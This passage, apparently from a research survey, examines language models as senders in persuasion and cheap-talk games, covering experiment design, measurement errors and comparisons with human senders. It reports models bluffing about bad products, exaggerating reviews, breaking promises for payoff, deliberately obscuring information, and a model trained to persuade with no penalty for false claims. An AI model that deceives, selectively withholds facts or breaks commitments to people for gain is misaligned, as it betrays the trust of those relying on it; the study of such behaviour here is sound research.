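Prompts for the hotel game ask the model to pick one of seven existing reviews. Because the model can't invent anything, the experimenter can measure exaggeration in every round by comparing the chosen review's score with the hotel's average. A scripted expert or a human sender can choose from the same reviews, which makes them easy to compare with the model. However, the experiment can't show whether the model writes persuasively.

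A yes/no recommendation gives the cleanest test of the theory. The experimenter counts how often the seller recommends a bad product and compares that share with q. In the GLEE game above, a seller who recommends 40 percent of bad products bluffs four times as often as a committed seller would. The message needs no interpretation, but it also lacks any wording that might make it persuasive.

Senders who write freely use vague praise, partial admissions, invented details and appeals to trust. GLEE's persuasion games contain about 140,000 written messages, averaging roughly 50 words. Comparing these messages with theory requires classifying each one, for example as a recommendation or a warning. "It may not suit everyone, but many buyers love it" could be either, and classification errors carry over into the measured rate of lying.

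The type of message also changes the outcome. With a long-lived buyer whose values the seller knew, the share of good products sold fell by 13.6 percentage points and the share of bad products rejected fell by 12.7 when the seller used free text instead of yes/no recommendations. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a seller can build trust through a consistent record when product quality is revealed after every round, and that free language may only add noise. The extra mistakes may equally come from the buyers, most of whom were also language models.

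### An example for the hotel game

This prompt is an illustration written for the app's payoffs, and its reviews are invented. It uses hotel B from the previous section, which averages 7.9.

> You are a travel agent. In each of ten rounds, you offer a customer a different hotel. You earn 1 point if the customer books and 0 points if not. Your goal is to earn as many points as possible over the ten rounds.
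>
> The customer earns 1 point for booking a hotel with an average score of 8 or more, or for staying home if the average is lower. The customer knows how you earn points and learns after each round whether the hotel was good.
>
> You will see seven reviews with their scores. Choose any one to send to the customer, who will read its text but will not see any scores. You cannot change the review.
>
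> Round 3. In round 1, you sent a review scored 9.6, the customer booked, and the hotel was good. In round 2, you sent a review scored 9.2, the customer booked, and the hotel was bad.
>
> 1 (5.4): Tiny room above a noisy bar.
> 2 (7.1): Clean, but the heating didn't work.
> 3 (7.5): Decent value. Slow check-in.
> 4 (7.9): Friendly staff, thin walls.
> 5 (8.3): Good location, small bathroom.
> 6 (8.8): Excellent breakfast and a view of the river.
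> 7 (10): A perfect weekend. We'd go back tomorrow.
>
> Reply in JSON with two fields: "reason", a short explanation of your choice, and "review", a number from 1 to 7.

JSON is a standard text format for labeled data. The reason comes before the choice because a model writes its reply in order, and an explanation written afterward can't influence the choice.

Suppose the reply is `{"reason": "The last hotel was bad, so a perfect review may look suspicious.", "review": 6}`. The program checks that the second field is a whole number from 1 to 7, looks up review 6, and sends the customer only its stored text. If the customer books, the sender earns 1 point and the customer earns 0. On the exaggeration scale that Apel and colleagues used, the honest choice is the 7.9 review and the limit is the 10. Review 6 scores 8.8, which is (8.8 − 7.9)/(10 − 7.9), or about 43 percent, of the way from the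 first to the second. The program saves the raw reply with these numbers and adds the result to the history for round 4.

The stated reason helps identify misunderstandings, but it doesn't prove what produced the choice. Rerunning the same round with a history in which the round 2 hotel was good would better test whether the sender is responding to lost trust.

### Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion

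The prompts discussed so far describe a game and let the model choose its strategy. Li and colleagues instead search for the strategy that is best according to theory and express it in ordinary language.

Their recommendation-letter game is the seller's game with v = 2 and a prior of 1/3. The seller is a professor, the buyer is an employer, and the products are strong and weak students. A professor who can commit should therefore recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones.

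A language model generates a profile of each student, with grades, projects and internships. The sender model turns the profile into a letter, and the receiver model reads the letter and decides. Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, for all of this. Searching through every possible letter would be hopeless, so they search through short style instructions, each with a category such as "Tone" and a value such as "Positive". The sender's strategy is then a set of styles with a probability for each. The search goes as follows:

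1. Start with one style instruction for each player.
2. Let the models play the game under every combination of styles, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as an ordinary game and solve it, which gives each player a mix of styles.
4. Ask a language model for new styles that would earn a player more against the opponent's current mix, and include the best earlier attempts and their scores in the request.
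5. Add the new styles to the table and return to step 2, stopping when the search produces nothing new.

The setup represents commitment by including the professor's styles and their probabilities in the receiver's prompt. The search also applies a penalty when the employer would do better by not following the letter. Such a letter violates what theorists call obedience, the condition that a recommendation should be worth following for someone who knows the sender's rule.

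To compare the results with the textbook game, Li and colleagues had a model rate how strongly each letter supports the student, and rounded the rating to "recommend" or "don't recommend". With this rounding, the sender came close to the known solutions for the letter game, a courtroom and police patrols. After ten passes through the search, the players could still gain about 0.1 by switching strategies, which is small but not negligible when a hire is worth 1. Performance was slightly worse without the rounding, and it dropped noticeably in a version with several rounds, where the receiver remembers the past and the style can depend on the history.

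Removing the obedience penalty changed the rate of lying substantially, but removing the commitment text from the receiver's prompt had little effect. Li and colleagues suggest that commitment arises by itself when a sender has a reputation to protect. A simpler explanation is that the penalty is enough to produce the committed solution, because theorists calculate that solution by maximizing the sender's payoff subject to obedience. If so, the experiment shows that a search over prompts can find roughly the right rate of lying, but not that the receiver model understood and used the sender's commitment.

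Outside the laboratory, a sender can't write its strategy into a customer's prompt. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) presents a method in which the sender explains during the conversation its rule for giving information. This would work with a human receiver, but the receiver has only the sender's word that the rule is real.

### Choosing the framing together with the signal

In the letter game, one message carries both the style and the facts about the student. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) separates them into framing and a signal. Framing is wording that stays the same whatever the truth is, such as a clothing brand's slogan, and it shifts the receiver's belief before any specific information arrives. The signal depends on the truth, as when a brand discounts some kinds of products more often than others. The sender chooses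 both in advance.

The seller's example shows why it helps to choose the slogan and the signal together. Suppose the seller has committed to recommending half of the bad products (q = 0.5), but the buyer starts with a belief of 0.33 instead of 1/3. After a recommendation, the buyer puts the chance of a good product at 0.33/(0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5), or 49.6 percent, and doesn't buy. Sales fall from 2/3 of rounds to zero. A slogan that raised the belief to 1/3 would restore sales to 2/3. If the seller can also adjust the signal, the slogan hardly matters, because lowering q to about 0.49 keeps sales at about 66 percent.

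Dütting and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. If the signal is fixed, tiny errors in estimating the receiver's belief can cause large losses, and finding the best framing is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the sender chooses both the signal and the framing, small errors cause only small losses (except possibly when the receiver has almost ruled something out), and good approximate solutions are easier to compute.

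In the practical method, one language model proposes a framing, a second estimates what a typical audience member would believe after reading it, and a third scores the framing's soundness from 0 to 1, so that false claims count against it. A linear program (a standard optimization technique), not a language model, then computes the best signal for the estimated belief. The method multiplies the sender's expected payoff by the soundness score and returns the result to the first model, along with an account of what changed since the last attempt, so that the model can revise the framing.

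Dütting and colleagues tried this on an invented outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. The search started from Patagonia's real slogan and description. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both found framings that scored higher than this text, and Claude, which made bolder changes, got the higher score of the two. To check the models' belief estimates, the researchers asked 55 people which product type in a pair better described the brand. GPT-5.2's estimates for the original text were very close to the beliefs derived from these answers, and Claude's ranked the four product types in the same order as people did.

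However, the check covered only the original text. GPT-5.2 also supplied the beliefs used to score the new slogans, so the improvement shows that the method can find wording that GPT-5.2 predicts will work. That wording may exploit errors in GPT-5.2's predictions, and testing the winning slogans on people would show whether it does.

### What goes wrong, and how to check

The simplest failure is that the model misreads the payoffs, in which case its messages can look honest or cunning for no strategic reason. Hasani Balyani and colleagues checked for this by asking each model, outside the game, which action the receiver wants and which action the sender wants. The reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 attempts, and the other models did so in 39 of 60. Much of that gap comes from Llama-3.3-70B, which had a pass rate of 7 percent.

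People also misread games. Of the people who reached the quiz at the end of GLEE's persuasion games, 18 percent couldn't identify the product's price, and Shapira and colleagues removed them from the data. A quiz for a model playing GLEE's seller should ask what Alice earns if Bob buys a bad product, what Bob loses, and whether Bob will find out. It's best to ask in a separate conversation, because the questions might coach the model on how to play.

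In the hotel game, the receiver should see only words, not scores. If the model copies out the review, it may include the score or add a comment. Having the model return only a number, as in the example, prevents this. If the model writes its own messages, the program can search each one for digits and phrases such as "top-rated" before sending it. The review texts need the same search because guests sometimes mention the score they gave.

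Refusals distort the results most when an experimenter drops them without checking when they happen. Suppose a model is given 100 bad hotels, refuses to send a message for 40, exaggerates for 45 and sends a frank review for 15. It exaggerated in 45 percent of cases, but leaving out the refusals raises the figure to 75 percent. Experimenters can check for this by counting refusals separately for good and bad hotels. Refusals also need their own label in the data so that they aren't confused with messages advising Bob not to buy, which are valid moves in the game.

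For invalid replies, Hasani Balyani and colleagues set limits before they collected any data:

| What they measured | Target | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | at least 95% | below 90% |
| Correct answers about the rules | at least 95% | below 90% |
| Empty replies | at most 2% | above 5% |
| Replies in the wrong format | at most 5% | above 10% |

Llama-3.3-70B broke the format in 16.4 percent of its replies, so the experimenters left it out of the combined results. Setting exclusion limits in advance prevents experimenters from seeing the results first and then choosing a cutoff that removes an inconvenient model.

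The program that reads the replies can also introduce errors. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' first version took the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and a message naming the range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51, then treated both as points on one scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program classified it as a sender that distinguishes only two intervals. The statistics looked normal. The researchers found the error by comparing the original text with the correct intervals. The same kind of program would read "I'd send the 8.8 review" as a request for review 8, which doesn't exist. Reading a sample of raw replies by hand, including some that the program accepted, would catch mistakes like these.

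A habit of honesty learned in training is the hardest failure to identify, because an honest message can also serve the sender's interests. Li and colleagues report that their standard model struggled to hide or blur information, so they added a step in which another model rates how well a draft obscures the truth and the sender revises it. Removing that step later made little difference. They also found that the standard model always ended up describing strong students accurately, whereas an "unaligned" version of Llama didn't, which they attribute to the standard model's alignment training. But accurate praise of a strong student also helps the professor get that student hired, so a habit of honesty that works against the professor's interests would show up in letters about weak students instead.

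The results of Hasani Balyani and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. They calculate payoffs when the receiver has learned from past data what each message means. With b = 0.12, a sender who reveals everything to that receiver loses about 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 for one who uses the equilibrium's two vague messages. The models that revealed nearly everything were therefore also choosing the option with the higher payoff, as the researchers point out.

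To test whether honesty is overriding the payoff, the experimenter needs a game in which lying clearly earns the seller more. One way is to run a single round with a scripted buyer who follows every recommendation, and say so in the seller's prompt. A seller who has passed the quiz and still warns the buyer about a bad product is giving up a certain sale. The experimenter can then reverse the payoff, so that the seller earns a point when the buyer avoids a bad product. If the messages stay the same under both payoffs, the stated payoff isn't driving them.

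## What strategies do language-model senders use?

Once a model's replies pass these checks, the experimenter can look for a strategy by grouping the messages according to the information the sender had about the quality of the current product and the outcome of the last round. The experimenter can then count the messages in each group and look for the scripted rule or theoretical policy that would have produced the most similar counts.

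### Classifying a sender's play

In this invented example, a model plays the sender in the hotel game. Each row covers 100 rounds, and each review counts as the best, mean or worst, depending on which of those scores is closest to its own.

| Current hotel | Last round | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | customer booked a bad hotel | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Good | anything else | 97 | 3 | 0 |
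| Bad | customer booked a bad hotel | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Bad | anything else | 75 | 20 | 5 |

Greedy, the scripted expert that always sends the best review, would have made the same choice in 287 of the 400 rounds (72 percent). Ambiguous, which sends the mean review for bad hotels, would have done so in 71 percent, and Honest in 52 percent.

By these totals, the model plays about equally like Greedy and like Ambiguous. The rows show that this is because the model praises bad hotels until a customer has just booked one, then tones down its praise for the next bad one. This rule matches the model's play in 337 rounds, or 84 percent. No scripted expert could follow it, because it requires three yes/no questions (is this hotel good, did the customer go last time, and was that hotel good?) and the experts' decision trees allow at most two.

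Whether a model exaggerates too much or too little, compared with theory, depends on the game. This model sent the best review for 95 of 200 bad hotels, or 48 percent. A committed seller in the app would send it for all 200, so by that standard the model exaggerates too little. In the GLEE game where a committed seller recommends only 10 percent of bad products, the model's 48 percent would be almost five times the committed seller's rate.

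As of December 2026, no study appears to have used a language model as the sender in the hotel game and compared it with the scripted experts. Shapira and colleagues used language models in that game only as receivers. The nearest precedent is the planning expert that Raifer and colleagues built, but it is a search program made for this one game. Nobody has shown whether a general-purpose model would outsell a program that always sends the best review. The evidence on how models behave as senders comes from other games.

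### Selling to other models

GLEE has the largest collection, with 13,500 persuasion games of 20 rounds each. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each played the seller in about 1,000 games and the buyer in about as many. The games come in 360 versions, which combine three prior probabilities that the product is good (1/3, 1/2 and 4/5), five buyer values for a good product (from 1.2 to 4 times the price) and three currency scales. The versions also vary whether the seller knows the buyer's value, whether messages are yes/no or free text, and whether the same buyer stays for all rounds or a new one arrives each round.

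Shapira and colleagues measure efficiency, the share of good products the buyer buys, and fairness, the share of bad products the buyer doesn't buy. An honest seller with a trusting buyer would score 100 percent on both. A buyer who never buys gives 0 percent efficiency and 100 percent fairness, and a buyer who always buys gives the reverse.

A seller can follow the theory and still score low on fairness. In 9 of the 15 combinations of prior and value, a buyer with no information would at least break even by buying every time. A committed seller would then recommend everything, and fairness would be zero. Averages over all 360 versions mix these games with ones in which the seller should almost never bluff.

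The last section gave one comparison between free text and yes/no recommendations. The table adds the other three, calculated by subtracting the estimates that Shapira and colleagues publish for each setting. Each of those estimates has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

| Buyer | Does the seller know the buyer's value? | Change in efficiency with free text | Change in fairness with free text |
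|---|---|---|---|
| Same buyer throughout | yes | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| Same buyer throughout | no | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| New buyer each round | yes | −19.0 | −22.0 |
| New buyer each round | no | −11.5 | −15.6 |

With free text, buyers bought fewer good products and more bad ones, so their choices followed quality less closely. When the value was known, the gap between the purchase rates for good and bad products shrank by 26.3 points with a repeat buyer and by 41 points with new buyers. Greater eagerness or suspicion alone would have moved both purchase rates in the same direction.

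This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that free language mainly adds noise when sellers can build trust through a visible record. They contrast persuasion with GLEE's bargaining games, where there is no hidden truth to reveal and messages improved both measures.

Comparing repeat and new buyers tests this explanation. If a visible record makes free language unnecessary, free language should do the least damage where buyers see the least of that record. GLEE's new buyers see only two percentages about past sales and none of the past recommendations, yet free text did more damage with them than with repeat buyers. This counts against the part of the explanation about trust but is compatible with the part about noise. Repeat buyers can learn how to interpret the seller's praise by comparing earlier praise with how the products turned out, which new buyers can't do.

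It's still unclear whether the noise comes from sellers, who may lie more when they write freely, or from buyers, who may misread honest messages. GLEE's data are public, so a researcher could label each written message as a recommendation or a warning and compare how often sellers recommend bad products in each format. If the rates are the same, the noise comes from the buyers. A new experiment could also hide the product's quality after each round. If Shapira and colleagues are right, free text should then do less harm.

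The models differed only modestly as sellers. Shapira and colleagues estimated each model's earnings relative to a baseline, Gemini 1.5 Flash, adjusting for the version of the game and the opponent. Gemini 1.5 Pro earned the most, 6.3 points above the baseline, followed by Grok 2 (4.6), GPT-4o (4.3) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.0). Each estimate has a margin of error of 2.4 points, so the order of these four is uncertain. Five other models were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

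A seller earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so these figures could reflect earned trust or successful bluffing. No seller model produced the highest efficiency and fairness with every buyer, and having the same model play both roles made no difference to either measure.

### Do models lie when it pays?

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly announced the true number plus b, as the last section described, rather than sending the vague messages that theory predicts. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the announced numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. No reasoning model adopted the equilibrium's intervals unless the prompt mentioned them.

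Whether this is lying depends partly on what the receiver knows about b and partly on whether the number is a claim about the truth. Most messages were just a number, sent to a receiver who was about to choose a number. If the truth is 0.5 and b is 0.12, the message "0.62" could be a request for the action the sender wants. Prompting the sender for a full sentence would help distinguish claims from requests.

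Exaggerating didn't benefit the senders, because the receiver in this study was a statistical estimator that had learned what each number meant. At b = 0.12, the median sender loss was 0.0163, slightly more than if the senders had told the plain truth. With this receiver, vagueness would have led to an even larger loss, as the last section showed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their results don't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender, and they propose testing that next.

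*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games for three to five players, in which players can often gain by breaking their word. The prompt lists the actions that the model and the other players have publicly announced, and the model then chooses what to actually do. Shi and colleagues ran each scenario five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

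This average depends heavily on which promises the experimenters assigned. In one of the games, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to its contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping everything. A player who cares only about the payoff therefore contributes nothing regardless of the promise, and breaks five of the six possible promises, or 83 percent. GPT-5 and three other models broke 83 percent in this version, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42 percent and Qwen3-30B broke none. If the assigned promises had all been to contribute nothing, a payoff maximizer would have kept every one and appeared honest.

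Shi and colleagues also sort the broken promises by who benefits, assuming that the other players keep theirs:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the player without hurting the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the player but hurts the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group at no gain to the player | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The gap between the first two rows could mean that models hold back when breaking a promise would hurt others, or that they find some games easier to optimize, since the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games. In the token game, where every profitable broken promise hurts the group, four of the nine models took every opportunity.

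Some broken promises that help neither side may be attempts to outguess the other players. In one game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its promise in every scenario of the three-player version. In half of these scenarios, breaking its promise would have lost it money if the others had kept theirs, but could have benefited it if they had broken theirs too.

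For each of 20,428 broken promises, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how clearly the model's explanation acknowledged the break. Most models usually acknowledged it weakly or not at all. They take this as a sign of unreflective payoff maximization more than deliberate deception, though they note that a model may not write down all of its reasoning. The prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", which also makes omissions harder to interpret.

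Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, which means no model chose to make a promise. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That's plausible but untested. A model might treat an assigned promise as part of the scenario rather than as its own commitment, especially when the prompt tells it to maximize its outcome.

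A sender can also mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. The hotel game restricts every sender to choosing among true statements, but most other experiments don't measure this selection. Cheng and You (2025) come closest to measuring it in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They took claims from four collections of human arguments and had a sender model argue for each claim to a receiver model, which stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They then used a language model to label the persuasion techniques in the messages. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common techniques for both small and large senders.

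This suggests that the senders relied mainly on information, but it doesn't show that the information was true, because an invented statistic would also count as evidence. The claims are also controversial and have no agreed answer, so an experimenter can't sort the messages by true quality the way the hotel table does. To find out whether a sender selects facts, the experimenter could give it a fixed list of true facts for and against a claim, then record which ones it mentions, which it leaves out, and whether it invents others.

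### Do newer or larger models come closer to theory?

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of improvement. It had five models solve games in 62 settings with known theoretical solutions, covering persuasion and the division of money. Lin and colleagues prompted the models to be rational and self-interested, then calculated the correlation between the models' answers and the theoretical ones, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

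| Model | Type | Correlation with theory |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | chat | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | chat | 0.28 |

Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed. But a high correlation shows only that a model's answers rise and fall with the correct ones, not that they match. For example, a sender that always lied half as often as is optimal in theory would have a perfect correlation.

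Another of their experiments measures earnings in a persuasion game with the same payoffs as the seller's example with v = 2 and a prior of 1/3, in which a committed seller earns 2/3 per round. When the same player always proposed the rule for giving information, o3 averaged 0.66 as the proposer, almost exactly what the committed seller earns. When the players took turns proposing, the final proposer averaged 0.49. Lin and colleagues conclude that much of the sender's power comes from proposing first, in addition to knowing something the receiver doesn't.

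These are textbook problems, so a model may have recalled the solution instead of working it out. Reasoning models often named the correct intervals when the prompt stated how many the equilibrium has. As a control, Hasani Balyani and colleagues also gave them a number that was too high by two. No equilibrium has that many intervals. With b = 0.12 and N = 4, for instance, the formula for the length of the first interval, (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, gives −0.47.

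Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the false number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, depending on b. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5, which had done well with the correct number, now mostly sent labels such as "Interval 9". The control can't show whether GPT-5.5 had calculated the intervals earlier or produces a set of intervals for whatever number it receives.

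Even a model that can find the equilibrium may do worse by playing it. Telling models the correct number of intervals increased their own losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and b, because full disclosure worked better against the statistical receiver.

In GLEE, newer and larger models weren't reliably better sellers. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned no more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Llama 3.1-405B did no better than the much smaller Llama 3.3-70B. The one reasoning model, o3-mini, ranked in the middle.

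Cheng and You did find that stronger models persuaded more. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, these were the average gains on the seven-point scale:

| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

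Size alone explains little of this, since Llama's 70B model barely beat its 8B model. A model that persuades more also doesn't necessarily follow the theory more closely. Bayesian persuasion predicts the largest gains when the receiver starts out undecided, because someone firmly opposed is hard to persuade and someone who already agrees has little room to move. Cheng and You report that gains were generally larger when receivers started with medium to high confidence in the claim, and say this closely mirrors the prediction. The weak results with skeptical receivers fit the prediction, but the large gains with receivers who already leaned toward the claim don't.

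The gains are also surprisingly large if the receiver is Bayesian, as the theory assumes. A Bayesian receiver who knows how the sender chooses its messages can't become more favorable on average, because encouraging messages must be balanced by discouraging ones. Its stated position can still rise on average if the sender keeps moving its belief just far enough to reach the next point on the seven-point scale. But if the points cover similar ranges of belief, this adds at most about one point. DeepSeek-R1's average gain was 1.27 points, so either the receiver started out too skeptical of these claims or it discounted one-sided arguments less than a Bayesian would.

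### Why the studies disagree

Depending on the study, language-model senders appear to reveal almost everything, break most of their promises, or work out how often it is best to lie. The experiments differ in what the sender would gain by misleading someone and in who receives the message.

| Study | The model's task | Reward for misleading | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues (GLEE) | sell a product | extra sales, though the prompt leaves this mostly implicit | language models |
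| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | send a message about a number | none with this receiver | a statistical estimator |
| Shi and colleagues | keep or break an assigned promise | a higher payoff in many scenarios | none; the other players' promises are fixed |
| Cheng and You | argue for a claim | more support from the receiver | small language models |
| Lin and colleagues | propose a rule for giving information | up to 2/3 per round instead of 1/3 | language models |

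Payoffs seem to explain the senders' behavior better than the wording of the prompt does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models sent almost equally revealing messages whether the prompt emphasized payoff or honesty. Shi and colleagues also told models to maximize their payoff, and saw widespread promise-breaking. Revealing the truth was close to the best option in the number game, while breaking a promise often earned a higher payoff in the promise games. A player who simply followed the stated payoff would therefore show both behaviors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B are partial exceptions, since they kept many promises in the token game when breaking them would have earned more.

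The receiver can matter more than the sender. When Cheng and You kept DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and changed the receiver, its average gain in one round was 0.23 with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.71 with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.48 with Mistral-7B. Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker sender, gained 1.21 with Mistral-7B, more than five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained with Llama-3.1-8B. A study that used only one of these receivers could therefore greatly overstate or understate how persuasive a sender is.

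The choice of receiver matters even more when the sender is trained. Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a reward. The reward was the rise in support from Llama-3.1-8B, with no penalty for false claims. Over three rounds, the trained sender's average gain with that receiver rose from 0.21 to 0.38. With one of the two training methods, it also rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B. The training therefore improved persuasion of other receivers too, but not equally.

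*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares two ways of training three models as senders, both using only simulated receivers. The receivers were either all Bayesian or a mixture of types. Training with the mixture led to larger average changes in belief on cases not used in training. In the paper's case studies, senders trained this way anticipated counterarguments, put more emphasis on causal links and used weak evidence more carefully.

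To check their receiver, Cheng and You had 45 participants read 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama-3.1-8B and judge the receiver's decisions. The results indicated that the receiver's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. Cheng and You did not measure whether the same arguments would have changed the participants' own minds.

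## How do language-model senders compare with human senders?

In GLEE's persuasion game, people playing the seller earned more than any of the thirteen language models. In free conversation, however, several experiments have found models at least as persuasive as people. The game and the conversations test different skills. Both results are easier to interpret alongside older laboratory work, which found that human senders tend to reveal more than theory predicts.

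### How people send in laboratory games

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at UCLA. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender reported a number, or named several and let the computer pick one at random. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the secret number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded that number by d, an amount both players knew. No two students played each other more than once, so senders had no reputation to protect.

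In theory, less information gets through as d grows. Suppose the receiver answers a report of 1 with action 1, and any other report with action 6, the average of 3, 5, 7 and 9. With d = 2, a sender who sees a 1 wants action 3, which is closer to 1 than to 6, so the sender reports the 1. With d = 4, the same sender wants action 5, which is closer to 6, so the sender pretends to have seen a higher number. Every other way of grouping the numbers also fails when d = 4, leaving only babbling.

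The table compares the predicted correlations with what the students did. In the first pair of columns, a correlation of 1 means reports always matched the secret number, and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

| d | Number and report: predicted | Observed | Report and action: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
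| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicted, reports became less informative as interests diverged. But except at d = 0.5, where the theory predicts complete honesty, senders revealed more and receivers trusted them more than it predicted. The d = 4 results come from 580 plays of the game. In one session of 31 rounds with d = 4, the students showed no clear movement toward the equilibrium. The journal version, Cai and Wang (2006), reports the same main findings.

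When senders reported "5" at d = 4, the secret number was 1 in 44 percent of cases and 5 in 29 percent. If the reports were babble, each number would have appeared in a fifth of cases. The excess of 1s is consistent with senders reporting the action they wanted (1 + 4), and the excess of 5s with senders telling the truth. The secret number behind a "5" averaged 3.25, so a receiver who understood this mixture would have chosen an action of about 3.

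Receivers didn't benefit from the extra information. At d = 4, they averaged 65.8 points, while a receiver who ignored every report and always chose 5 could expect 71.6. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in the babbling equilibrium. The reports were informative, but many receivers took them too literally, which benefited the senders.

Cai and Wang sorted about three quarters of the students into types. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. Slightly more sophisticated senders expect to be believed and report the action they want, while receivers at that level expect this and subtract d. If an honest sender reports a 7 to a receiver who subtracts 4, the receiver chooses 3 and both do worse. Mismatches like this help explain why, at d = 1.2 and d = 2, the receiver's action followed the secret number less closely than predicted even though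 the reports were more informative.

The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly announced the true number plus the sender's bias, just as this second type of sender does. According to *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, human senders also generally exaggerate naively by adding some amount to the truth, and 25 years of experiments have given little or no support to the predicted intervals. Model senders that ignore the equilibrium and reveal too much therefore behave much as people do. It is harder to say whether models or people reveal more. Both experiments found that senders revealed more information than predicted at roughly equivalent gaps (1.2 on Cai and Wang's scale, where the numbers are two apart, and 0.12 on Hasani Balyani and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1), but they measured that information differently. The models also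 seem more uniform than the students, who were a mixture of types.

Researchers still debate why people reveal so much. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish explanations based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, from those based on limited strategic thinking, in which players start from the idea of an honest sender and reason only a step or two beyond it, so some honesty remains. Similarly, a language model might reveal the truth because its training favors honesty or because it doesn't reason far enough to see the advantage of being vague.

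People also use commitment sensibly. In slides on an experiment that varied commitment and whether senders could lie, Frechette (2017) reports that senders learned to exploit commitment and receivers learned how to respond. When receivers were harder to convince, senders gave them more information, as Bayesian persuasion predicts.

Commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie, because a rule fixed in advance gives receivers a reason to listen. It made communication less informative when senders could withhold facts but not misstate them, which also fits the theory. Without commitment, a seller who can prove that a product is good will do so, and buyers learn to treat silence as bad news, so they find out nearly everything. A committed seller can instead hide some bad products among the good ones.

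However, people conveyed more information than theory predicts when they couldn't lie and less when they could. That shortfall is consistent with Cai and Wang's results, because in theory a committed sender should reveal a good deal, whereas a sender without commitment at d = 4 should reveal nothing. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, o3 earned almost exactly what a committed seller should in theory. This suggests that a strong reasoning model may follow the theory more closely than people do, although o3 played a different game, against other models, and may have been trained on the textbook solution.

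### People against models in GLEE

Shapira and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play GLEE's games against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives people's earnings on the same adjusted scale as the models', where zero represents Gemini 1.5 Flash's earnings in the same role. In GLEE's terms, players "negotiate" over a product's price and "bargain" over how to divide a sum of money.

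| Role | People | Range of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Seller in persuasion | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Seller in negotiation | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| First to make an offer in bargaining | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| First to receive an offer in bargaining | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |

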